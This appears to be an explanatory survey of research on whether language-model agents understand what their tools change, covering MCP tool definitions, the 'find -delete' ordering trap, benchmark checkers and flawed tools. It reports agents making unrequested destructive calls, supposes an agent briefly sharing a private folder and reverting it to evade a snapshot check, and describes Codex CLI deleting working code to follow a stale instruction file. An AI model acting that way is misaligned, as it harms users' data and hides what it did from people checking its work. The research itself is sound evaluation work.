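# How language-model agents understand what their tools actually do

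## What an agent is told about a tool, and what the tool does

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. A tool is anything the agent can operate, such as a function in a program, a shell command, a web service or a button on a screen. Agents write and run software, look up and change customer records, and manage calendars and mailboxes.

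A language model does not run its tools directly. It produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. For each tool, the model receives a name, a short description and a list of parameters, but usually not the code that runs. It can therefore write a formally correct call and still be wrong about what the call will change. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and why. Much of their work dates from 2026 and has circulated as preprints, before peer review.

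### The loop and the call

The harness first puts the user's request and a description of every available tool in the model's context (the text the model takes as input). The model then generates text. To call a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool with those arguments and appends the output to the context. The model continues from the extended context, and either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

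Harnesses and tools from different makers need a common format for this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, provides one, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Under MCP, a server offers tools, and a client in the harness sends it one kind of request to list the tools and another to call one. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, a tool definition consists of a name, a description, an input schema and some optional fields, including annotations that label the tool's behaviour. The schema, which is the machine-readable part, lists the parameters, their types and which ones the caller must supply.

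A tool that runs shell commands could have this definition, in the JSON notation that MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Run a shell command and return its output",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

A call that fits the schema supplies the one required argument, a string of text:

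```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "arguments": { "command": "find . -name '*.tmp' -delete" }
}
```

The schema fixes only the shape of the call, so any string would fit a string parameter. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) separates interface validity from execution validity. A call has interface validity if its arguments match the declared schema, and execution validity if it can also run in its environment, for example because the file it names exists. A call can have both and still do something other than what the caller wanted.

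### One command in two orders

The command in that call removes temporary files. `find` is a standard Unix program that goes through a directory and everything beneath it. The dot stands for the current directory, `-name '*.tmp'` matches names ending in `.tmp`, and `-delete` removes files. If the same words are reordered as `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`, the syntax is still valid, but the command removes everything below the directory.

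The difference comes from the way `find` reads its arguments. According to the manual for GNU's widely used version of the program (GNU, 2024), the arguments after the starting directory form a logical expression, which `find` evaluates for each file. Tests and actions both return true or false, but actions such as `-delete` also have side effects. If the user writes no operator between two parts, `find` assumes "and". It works from left to right and stops as soon as the outcome is certain, so if the left side of an "and" is false, it skips the right side.

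In the first version, the name test returns false for `notes.txt`, so `find` never reaches `-delete` for that file. In the second version, `-delete` comes before any test, so `find` removes the file before comparing its name with the pattern. GNU's entry for `-delete` includes a warning that putting it first makes `find` "try to delete everything below the starting points you specified".

People make this mistake too. In a 2022 thread on the GNU mailing list, a user who wanted to remove one video file complained that putting `-delete` first in a `find` command had deleted everything in the current directory. Berny (2022), a maintainer of the program, replied that `find` had done exactly what the user asked, and moved the warning up to follow the first sentence about `-delete`. When the tutorial site Baeldung reproduced the mistake on a test directory, `find` deleted the directory without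 giving an error message.

`find` normally prints the names of the files it selects, but with `-delete` it prints nothing unless a removal fails. Suppose the current directory holds `notes.txt`, `draft.tmp` and a folder `photos` with `cat.jpg` and `cache.tmp` inside. The first version leaves `notes.txt` and `photos/cat.jpg`, while the second deletes everything in the directory. If every removal succeeds, neither version prints anything, so an agent can't tell from the output which files were deleted.

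### The function and the part of it that the agent sees

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as a set of four things, *t* = {*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*}: its name, the documentation of its behaviour, its parameters and the executable function. The model generates text from the user's request and each tool's *n*, *d* and *p*. The harness runs *e*, which the model does not see, and adds the result *r* = *e*(args) to the context.

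This notation leaves out what the function does to the world. State is everything a tool can read or change, such as files, database records and sent messages. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, includes it: a call takes the current database and the action to a new database and an observation. Combining the two, a tool is a function

*f*(*s*, *x*) = (*s*′, *r*)

where *s* is the state before the call, *x* the arguments, *s*′ the state afterwards and *r* the result. A side effect is any difference between *s* and *s*′, whether or not *r* reports it. For the two `find` commands *s* is the same and *r* is the same, but *s*′ differs by two files and a folder.

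The agent usually gets only *r*. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which sets agents to work on customer records, the agent observes the conversation, the tool results and the schemas, but not the raw records. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must choose actions while seeing only part of its environment. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the hidden parts include every tool's implementation and whether each service is currently working. In *τ-bench* the function is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same new state. Real services can time out or fail halfway, so a more general model replaces the single *s*′ with a probability for each possible outcome.

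An agent may thus not know *f*, as when it misunderstands what an early `-delete` does, or it may know *f* perfectly but not know *s*, as when it has never listed the directory. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) shows that not knowing *s* can make any model fail, however capable. If two different states produce the same observation, and no single next step is safe in both, then a model that sees only the observation cannot be sure of choosing correctly. The agent could detect the `find` mistake, however, because it has its own command in the context and could work out what happened from the order of the words, or it could list the directory. A fair test of whether a model understands a tool should therefore supply the relevant state, or a way to read it.

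How much the model can know about *f* beforehand depends on the tool. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, treats the definition as everything the model knows about a tool's behaviour before calling it. That is true of a company's private tools but not of `find`. The definition of `run_command` above doesn't mention `find`, so whatever the model knows about the program comes from its training data, which probably includes the manual and many examples of its use. Some tools are also hard to describe. Hallinan and colleagues distinguish tools whose behaviour nobody has written down, though someone could, from tools such as search engines, whose makers cannot predict every result.

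Even a good schema tends to cover only part of *f*. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that schemas describe how to call a tool, but not when the call is appropriate or what state it leaves behind. Their remedy borrows from classical planning, a branch of AI that has represented each action since the STRIPS system by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what is true after it). For example, a tool that updates a calendar needs an event's identifier and produces a changed event.

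### Scope, defaults and repetition

The scope of a call is the set of things it reads or changes. `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` has a wider scope than a hurried reader may expect. It searches every subdirectory, and its pattern also matches hidden files, whose names begin with a dot. It isn't restricted to ordinary files either, so it will delete an empty folder named `old.tmp`. The preprint *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) records scope as a "footprint" of the resources that each tool reads and writes. Its tool for changing a calendar event touches only the event whose identifier the caller gives, while its tool for finding events reads all of them.

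Part of the scope often comes from defaults, the values or behaviours a tool uses when the caller doesn't specify them. By default, GNU `find` starts from the current directory, joins two tests with "and", and searches subdirectories to any depth. None of these defaults appears in the command, so someone who reads only the command has to remember them.

Other defaults set how long a server keeps data. Since its July 2026 revision, MCP has had no session that links one request to the next. For a shop's server that needs to remember a basket, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement recommends returning an identifier that the model must pass back with every later call. The server's developers decide how long it keeps the basket. The specification advises them to state the limit in the tool's description, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours without activity, so that the model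 can see the limit when it creates a basket.

A call is idempotent if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. If *g*(*s*) is the state a call leaves when it starts from *s*, this means *g*(*g*(*s*)) = *g*(*s*) for every *s*. The term is common in web programming. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that a client unsure whether a request arrived can safely send it again if the method is idempotent. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email is not, since the recipient gets a second copy. An idempotent call can still do harm. Both versions of the `find` command are idempotent as long as nobody adds files between runs, but the wrong version deletes everything on the first run, so the second has nothing left to delete.

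### Four types of effect

Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools into four types by what a call does to the state.

| Effect type | What a call does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments and touches no state | Adding two numbers |
| Read | Looks at the state and changes nothing | Searching a mailbox |
| Write | Changes the state in a way that someone can correct later | Adding an item to a shopping cart |
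| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Sending an email |

Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write from destructive actions by their consequences. Sending an email, the last example, removes nothing and adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because once the recipients have read the email, no later call can undo that. Payments and deletions also count as destructive.

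Each tool in the simulated office does one narrow thing, so one effect type per tool is enough. The effect type of a shell command, however, depends on its arguments. For example, `find . -name '*.tmp'` only reads, but adding `-delete` at the end makes it destructive, and both commands pass through the same `run_command` tool with the same description. A single label for a tool this general would be wrong for many of its calls.

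A system may include a description of a tool's effect without showing it to the model. Kovalenko and Redchych attach an effect type, an idempotence flag and a footprint to every tool, but the model does not receive this data by default. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, each tool file includes a few sentences on how the world should look after a successful call. An evaluator uses them to judge the outcome, but the model never receives them.

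### Three abilities that can be tested

An agent understands a tool, in a sense that an experiment can check, if it can predict what a call will do, state the effect when asked, and choose actions that take the effect into account. The tests do not depend on whether the agent also understands the tool in some deeper sense, which is a philosophical question.

Prediction means working out *s*′ from *s* and the call, before the call runs. An experimenter can show the model the four files from the example and one of the two `find` commands, and ask which files will remain. Running the command on a disposable copy of the directory gives the correct answer. The records Suresh Babu and Iyer use could be used to test prediction. Each contains the state before a call, the tool, its arguments, whether the call succeeded, what it returned and the state afterwards.

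To test whether a model can state a tool's effect, the experimenter asks it a question, such as what happens when `-delete` comes first, and checks the answer against the manual. A model could pass by repeating a warning from its training data and still fail to apply that warning to a particular directory.

For the third ability, nobody asks the agent about the effect. The user wants the temporary files deleted, and the agent has to put the name test first, list the matching files before deleting any, or ask for confirmation, all without being prompted. Experimenters can score this from the final state, as *τ-bench* does when it compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. They can also score it from the sequence of calls. Kovalenko and Redchych replay that sequence and check, for example, that the user had confirmed every destructive call, since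 an agent can take a risk and still reach the right state by luck.

Even testing a command safely takes some knowledge of the tool. GNU's manual for `find` suggests first running the command with `-print` in place of `-delete`, to list the files instead of removing them. But `-delete` also turns on `-depth`, an option that makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself, and this stops `-prune`, the instruction to skip a folder, from working. A test without `-depth` can therefore omit files that the real command would delete, so the manual advises adding `-depth` to the test explicitly.

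## What function-calling benchmarks measure and what they miss

A function-calling benchmark gives a model some tool descriptions and a request, then automatically scores the model's calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one of the most widely used, began by comparing the text of a call with a correct answer. Later versions added running the call, and then checking the state that a series of calls left behind. Other researchers now check each call in the series. An agent can pass all four kinds of check even if it has misunderstood what its tools do.

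### Comparing the call with a reference

BFCL's original checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, so differences in spacing don't matter. According to *APIGen* (2024), the checker looks for the correct function name, the required parameters and suitable data types. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that it also compares the call with a list of possible answers.

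The check doesn't require running any functions, so it takes little compute and gives the same score every time. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025), the paper presenting the benchmark, reports that the check can scale to thousands of functions. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of formats for tool descriptions, rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because no language model acts as judge.

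A checker that compares only the arguments, *x*, can accept a call that has the wrong effect, because the effect also depends on *s*, the state before the call. Suppose a user wants the agent to delete `draft.tmp`, and the reference answer is a call to `rm` with that file name. If the agent is working in a different folder that also contains a `draft.tmp`, its call matches the reference but deletes the wrong file.

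### Running the call

Some BFCL categories run the call and check the response. When the call goes to a real web service, the score depends partly on whether that service is working. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), IBM's report on a model trained for function calling, found these tests brittle because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. *Notation Matters* left out the categories that use live services because their responses change over time.

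Running a call seems to test something that matching its text does not. *ChatGLM* reports that overall accuracy on BFCL did not improve with model size, but scores on executed calls rose smoothly with size. These results are only weak evidence because they come from one family of models from 2024.

Checking the response tests the result, *r*, but not the state afterwards, *s*′. Both versions of the `find` command from the previous section print nothing when they succeed, so a benchmark that compared only their output would pass the version that deletes the whole directory.

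### Comparing the final state

BFCL's multi-turn categories compare states. They contain 200 conversations, each in four variants, in which the model works with eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. The user's messages are fixed in advance, and every turn has a list of reference calls that solve it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, a preprint from November 2026, read the source code of the checker. For each turn it works as follows:

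1. The checker decodes the model's calls and drops any step that it can't decode.
2. It runs the calls in order on one copy of the services, and runs the reference calls on another copy.
3. It compares the two copies attribute by attribute, but skips private attributes, whose names begin with an underscore.
4. It looks for every result of the reference calls among the results that the model has received so far, in any order.
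5. It passes the turn if the states match and no reference result is missing. If the reference makes a call and the model makes none, the turn fails.

An agent therefore loses no points for calls beyond the reference ones, such as deleting a file and creating it again with the same contents, or reading the same inbox four times. The checker also misses hidden state. The file system stores its current directory in a private attribute, so if the agent uses `cd` to move to the wrong directory, the checker doesn't detect the mistake unless a later call exposes it.

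The scripted user never answers questions. If the agent asks "Shall I delete this file?" and waits, it fails the turn whenever the reference includes a call. In the base set, 322 of the 734 reference turns include at least one destructive call, such as deleting a file, sending a message or booking a flight, and none of those calls follows a confirmation. Agents get credit for asking about missing information in the variants that withhold a function or a parameter, but they get no credit for asking permission in any variant. In earlier work on training, Kovalenko and Redchych found that a model trained to confirm before destructive calls lost about 1.5 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks because it did so.

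In many of the turns behind the figure of 322, a reasonable person would take the request itself as permission, because the simulated users state every value in their requests. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the reference solutions behave recklessly. The design is a bigger problem when a model is about to do something the user did not mention, because the model gains nothing by asking first.

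Benchmarks also differ in how they treat unrequested changes. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) objects that the database comparison in *τ-bench* tests only the target state and overlooks changes to unrelated records. The objection does not apply to the airline tasks in its successor, *τ²-bench*. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that these tasks compare a hash of the full database, a short code computed from the data that in practice changes if any record does. The telecom tasks test particular fields instead, so they can miss changes elsewhere. AppWorld, which simulates nine applications, uses unit tests (small programs that each check one condition) to confirm intended changes and catch unintended ones.

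Agent-Diff makes the rule on unintended changes explicit. Its agents write code that operates copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project-management service Linear. The benchmark saves every database table before and after the run and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each of its 224 tasks comes with assertions about the changes that the task should produce. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. Separate assertions require the deletion and the tag.

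Let Δ be the set of all changes, *A* the changes that the assertions account for, and *F* the changes to fields that the benchmark ignores, such as the time of the last update. A run is clean if

Δ \ (*A* ∪ *F*) = ∅

which means that no change is left unexplained. If a run isn't clean, its score is zero. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated record gets 0 out of 10. Without documentation for the services, the nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100.

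Even under this rule, an agent can pass after making a harmful change if it reverses the change before the run ends. For example, it could share a private folder with the whole company and withdraw access a minute later. The two snapshots would show the same permissions, although colleagues might have opened the folder in between.

### Checking the calls on the way

To catch such behaviour, a benchmark has to examine what happens during the run. ToolSandbox (2025) does this by specifying, for each task, intermediate states the agent must reach and states or events that must not occur. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general check, which replays an agent's calls and looks for the first one that can't run. A call can't run if the tool doesn't exist, the arguments violate the schema, a precondition is false or the call refers to a value that isn't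 there.

In one experiment, they had the model Llama-4 Maverick write a plan and follow it through 200 BFCL conversations, without any check of the plan beforehand. Every call could run in only 10 of the conversations, and all 10 succeeded. The other 190 contained at least one invalid call, yet 138 of them still succeeded. If *q* is the share of runs without an invalid call, *s* the success rate in those runs and *r* the success rate in the rest, the overall success rate is

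*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r* = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74

Of the 148 successes, 138 (93%) came after an invalid call. With the same set-up, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94% of conversations, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls. When a verifier checked the plan first, its success rate stayed at 94% and the share of runs with no invalid calls rose to 94%. The verifier did not help as consistently on customer-service tasks from *τ³-bench*, where a plan may go out of date as the user replies.

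A rejected call normally changes nothing, so many of these errors only waste time. The check is less useful for harmful calls that run. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the call is executable as long as the file exists, so it passes the check. Rezaeian and colleagues caution that executable calls may still be incorrect or unsafe.

### Scoring calls by their effects

CAREFUL-Bench, the scoring layer that Kovalenko and Redchych add to BFCL, evaluates calls by how they change the state. BFCL's 128 function descriptions cover arguments and return values, but never whether a call deletes, sends or pays. To find these effects, the researchers put a simulated service in a known state, made a call and compared the state before and after, including the private attributes that BFCL skips. They took calls from the 800 reference solutions and from 4,388 logged conversations with six models, and added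 2,041 successful test calls of their own to cover every function.

A function counted as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. A write counted as idempotent if repeating the call never changed anything more in the tests. There were 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Some of these results are hard to guess from the functions' descriptions. Deleting a file with `rm` is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying one with `cp` isn't. Entering a named subfolder with `cd` is idempotent, but moving up one level with `cd ..` isn't.

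Running a function can't settle whether a write is destructive, which here also includes overwriting data and acting in the physical world, so the two researchers and two Claude models labelled the functions independently. Their agreement on the writes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for instance, about overwriting a file, which both models but neither researcher considered destructive. The final list contains all 24 functions that at least one of the four considered destructive.

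The program scores a run by replaying the run's log call by call and comparing it with the reference for the same turn. A destructive call is unrequested if the reference doesn't use that function in the turn, or uses it fewer times than the agent does. A conversation succeeds "under effect safety" if it passes BFCL's own checker, contains no unrequested destructive call and doesn't repeat a non-idempotent write by mistake. The result depends heavily on how the reference does the task. If the reference used `mv`, an agent that moved the file by copying it and deleting the original would be marked as making an unrequested destructive call, even if the user would be equally happy. Kovalenko and Redchych don't say that failed calls are exempt, so some of the counted calls may have changed nothing.

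The tests covered 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The $100 budget for commercial models was enough only for Claude Haiku 5.5 and part of the testing of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so larger commercial models are missing. The table gives six models' results on the 200 base conversations.

| Model | BFCL score (%) | Score under effect safety (%) | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
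| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 30 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0 | 23.0 | 77 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which leads under the official score, loses 14.5 points, or 29 conversations that BFCL counted as successes. Sonnet loses 2.5 points and moves ahead of it. Each model's two scores come from the same logs, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain these losses. Across the four categories, the unrequested calls cluster in conversations where a function the task needs is missing, and models often call a destructive one instead.

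The counts depend on which functions are listed as destructive. Haiku's total over all four categories is 70 with the shortest list from an annotator and 201 with the final list. The models' ranking hardly changes between lists, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B loses at least 14.0 points on the base set with every list.

Sonnet also made 459 reads beyond the reference on the base set, compared with 67 for Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Extra reads don't count against safety, and some may be sensible checks, but they add input tokens because each step sends the whole conversation to the model again. Steps the reference did not need account for 2 to 28% of all input tokens, depending on the model.

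### What the stable ranking implies

On the base set, adding a penalty for destructive calls (effect safety) mostly preserves the official BFCL ranking of the 11 open models. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that the official score isn't seriously misleading about which of these models are better, though critics often treat BFCL as a test of syntax that reveals little about real behaviour. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as checking names and parameters without running the calls, but BFCL does run them in the multi-turn categories.

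The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A conversation can succeed under effect safety only if it also passes BFCL's checker, so the two scores are bound to be related. The 11 models' official scores also range from 0 to 77%, so a model can lose several points without changing rank. The correlation doesn't test syntax scores directly either, since both scores start from a comparison of states. It also leaves out the Claude models. Sonnet trails Llama-xLAM-2-8B in all four categories under the official score but leads in all four under effect safety.

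BFCL's multi-turn score is a reasonable guide to which of two open models is more capable when their scores are far apart, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular model will delete or send something without being asked.

### A user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych also added a scripted user to BFCL. When the agent proposes destructive actions, the user says yes if the reference includes at least one of them, and otherwise says no and repeats the request. If the agent asks for clarification, the user restates the request once.

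Haiku's average score rose from 49.1 to 53.5%, with 84 of the 800 conversations newly passing and 49 newly failing. Scores did not change for models that rarely ask the user questions, such as the two xLAM models. Qwen3-8B asked often but did not improve, since it didn't reliably act on the answers. Of the 38 times the user said yes, it made the approved destructive call only 11 times.

Of the 712 conversations that need a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with permission for every such call. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because many of the requests are explicit. But it does suggest that the models mostly ask questions to get missing information, and seldom because an action can't be undone. Labelling the functions with their effects made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested.

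### When the evaluator is wrong

All of these scores assume that the checker judges correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing official verdicts with those of human experts. Three annotators reviewed the request, calls, results, state changes and final answer in each of 496 runs, and settled disagreements by discussion. They overruled the benchmark in 92 runs, or 18.5%.

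| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Runs reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-bench* Retail | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model as judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax tree and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Of the 25 official failures in a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations, 20 were state mismatches. Some were real errors, such as an omitted action, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task. A strict comparison of states can therefore fail an agent that did what the user wanted, and can also miss the unnecessary deletion that CAREFUL-Bench counts.

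The errors in *τ²-bench* went in both directions: eight successful runs failed and three unsuccessful ones passed. In one wrong failure, the user cancelled two reservations and asked for the cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the checker searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The audit lists this example under the retail tasks, although it is about flights, so its labelling isn't perfectly reliable.)

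A state check can reward an agent for doing nothing. In one wrongly passed run, the user wanted to return two orders, but the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The checker passed the run because the expected database was also unchanged. An earlier checklist for benchmark design, which Bellibatlu and colleagues cite, reported a similar problem in the original *τ-bench*, where empty responses counted as successes.

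Using a language model as judge did not solve the problem. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same configuration and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, and so did the standard it was judged by, because the judge wrote new criteria for each task in every run.

The audit gives the direction of error only for *τ²-bench*, so the overall figure of 18.5% doesn't show whether benchmark scores are generally too high or too low. It also covers only one agent model per benchmark. The same paper proposes a new benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and reports 95.5% agreement with experts for it, but the tasks and models are different, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

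### When the tool is wrong

A checker can also compare states correctly and still give a misleading score if the simulated tools don't behave as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects in tools and one in an evaluator.

Auditors turned each tool's description into a contract, a set of conditions that a program can test. The description of `refuel_data`, a *τ²-bench* tool that adds mobile data to a phone line, requires the line to be active. When the auditors called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, drafted a bill for $80 and reported success. The code contains a check for active lines, but a developer had disabled it.

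None of the reference solutions the auditors replayed triggered this defect. To find out whether it could affect a score, they modified the reference solutions of 1,120 telecom tasks so that the agent suspended the line, added the data and then reactivated the line. The evaluator passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 after the auditors repaired the tool. The experiment shows that the evaluator can reward a forbidden action, but not how often real agents have benefited, because the auditors constructed these runs.

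Bellibatlu and colleagues audited AgentDojo, a benchmark for security in tool use, covering all 25 tools that their search identified as changing state. At least 5 did not behave as described. One tool for reserving a rental car repeats the end time in its success message but never stores that time. Another is supposed to remove a canceled event from the calendar, but the event still shows up in searches. The true number may be higher, because the automatic checker caught only 11 of the 51 faults that the auditors planted in real tools. The rate of 5 in 25 applies only to AgentDojo, because the auditors chose some of the other benchmarks knowing that they had defects.

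The most far-reaching case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the harness checks the format and replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but it writes nothing. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader uses the success message as evidence that the agent acted, then checks the content of the request. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0 to 71.33% for 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent wrote a suitable request. A careful agent that reread the record after submitting a change would find the old values and could reasonably conclude that the change had failed.

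## How agents read and misread tool documentation

Before an agent first calls an unfamiliar tool, it usually has little more information than the tool's definition. A coding agent may also have instruction files, manuals and notes that developers keep with the project. Some tools have no documentation, so an agent has to learn what they do by trying them. Existing documentation may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

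### What a name suggests

A model can guess most of what a call does from the name `delete_file` and a parameter called `path`, without reading the description. The guess works as long as the developers followed the usual conventions. ERPNext, a business-management system, has a field called `so_required`, which seems to make a sales order compulsory when its value is 1. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports that this value instead allows invoices without a sales order. Agents in the paper's tests discovered this by trial and error and noted it for later tasks.

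*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how names can mislead a model trained on function calls. If `fetch_data` read from a database in the training examples, the model may choose a function with that name even when it now queries an outside service. The model may also pass the number 10 to a parameter called `timeout` when the tool expects the text "10s". An unfamiliar naming style, such as `FetchData` for `fetch_data`, can also make a small model less reliable.

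To find out how much a model depends on names, Lin and colleagues masked them, replacing every function and parameter name in the test with a random string. The descriptions still contained everything the model needed, so a model that read them should have lost little. But xLAM-1B-fc, a small model built for function calling, performed much worse. The researchers' own Hammer models lost much less because their training data had masked names too, which left only the descriptions to indicate which function to call. The researchers also randomised the default values and moved them into the parameter descriptions.

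Later work found a smaller benefit. *ToolPRM* (2025) describes a model that scores a function call piece by piece while another model writes it. Trained with some masked examples, it averaged 85.61% on four BFCL categories, compared with 84.90% without them. But BFCL keeps the original names at test time, so a model that relies on names has few chances to fail.

Lin and colleagues masked functions and parameters together, so they could not tell which names the model had relied on. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (preprint, October 2026) describes a test that checks each clue separately. It changes one element at a time, either the tool's name, the wording of its description, the argument names or the wording of the argument descriptions. A model that fails only when the tool has a new name was relying on the old one. Another version of the test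 changes the names and the description together and shuffles the arguments.

The test also adds two or three similar tools to each request. For example, a request with `get_rate`, which returns an exchange rate for a given date, might also include `get_rate_forecast`, which predicts future rates. The list never exceeds ten tools, so a long context can't explain the errors.

The sharp drop under masking was measured in a one-billion-parameter model from 2024, so it doesn't show how much the large models of 2026 depend on names. Relying on a name can also be reasonable when the description is vague or leaves out an effect, because a conventional name such as `delete_file` may then be the better clue to what the call does.

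### Defects in published descriptions

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and nobody has to check that its descriptions match its code. For their preprint *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 public servers in March 2025 and paired each tool's description with its code. They used gpt-4o-mini to compare the two and list any problems. Each problem was added to an existing category if it resembled an earlier problem, and started a new category if it didn't. This produced 18 categories, which the researchers grouped under four qualities of a good description. These results depend on how well gpt-4o-mini reads code.

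The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, is a tool name that other tools share, such as `read_file`. A shared name can confuse an agent connected to several servers, but it doesn't misdescribe the tool. Other defects bear directly on what a call does. Descriptions gave a parameter the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, left out some of the tool's behaviour in 931, and described nonexistent behaviour in 572. They omitted side effects in 773 cases, equivalent to about 7% of the servers. The rate could be much higher among tools that change something, since many tools only read and have no side effects to describe.

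Wang and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions change which tool a model chooses. For ten kinds of server, a language model wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one of the four qualities, while the code stayed the same. The researchers replaced the tool names with random identifiers, so gpt-4o-mini had to choose by the descriptions. It received 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file." to full sentences with a path and a reason.

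| Quality | What it requires | Chosen with a good description (%) | Chosen with a poor description (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8 | 6.2 | +11.6 |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the code | 15.9 | 7.1 | +8.8 |
| Completeness | Parameters, return values and side effects | 14.3 | 8.4 | +5.9 |
| Conciseness | No needless detail | 10.6 | 9.1 | +1.5 |

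For very short requests, the gain from a clear statement of function rose to 14.2 points. For the most detailed requests, accuracy mattered slightly more than functionality. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards, then had the model choose between that server and four other real servers that did the same job. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

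The experiment ended when the model chose a tool. No tool ran, and nobody asked the model what the call would change, so the results don't show whether it understood the tool's effects. The result for completeness combines side effects with parameters and return values, so it doesn't show whether describing side effects made any difference. For the accuracy result, the model never saw the code and could not know which descriptions were true, so it must have responded to some difference in the wording, perhaps more precise detail. A false description with the same kind of detail might have done equally well.

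### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Developers use this file to record how a project works and which conventions it follows, but they often forget to update it. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its files for agents continued to describe the dashboard as a React 18 project for 13 days.

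In the preprint *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagree. In one, the file specifies `print` for status messages, while every existing module uses `logging`. The agent has to add a feature that involves four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's, and the request mentions neither. The projects cover 16 kinds of choice, each with the file and the code swapping conventions in some projects, so a general preference for `logging` can't determine the result. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol.

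The agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed the modules that used `logging` and said they violated `CLAUDE.md`. It followed the file less than half the time only when choosing how to store money and configuration.

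Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

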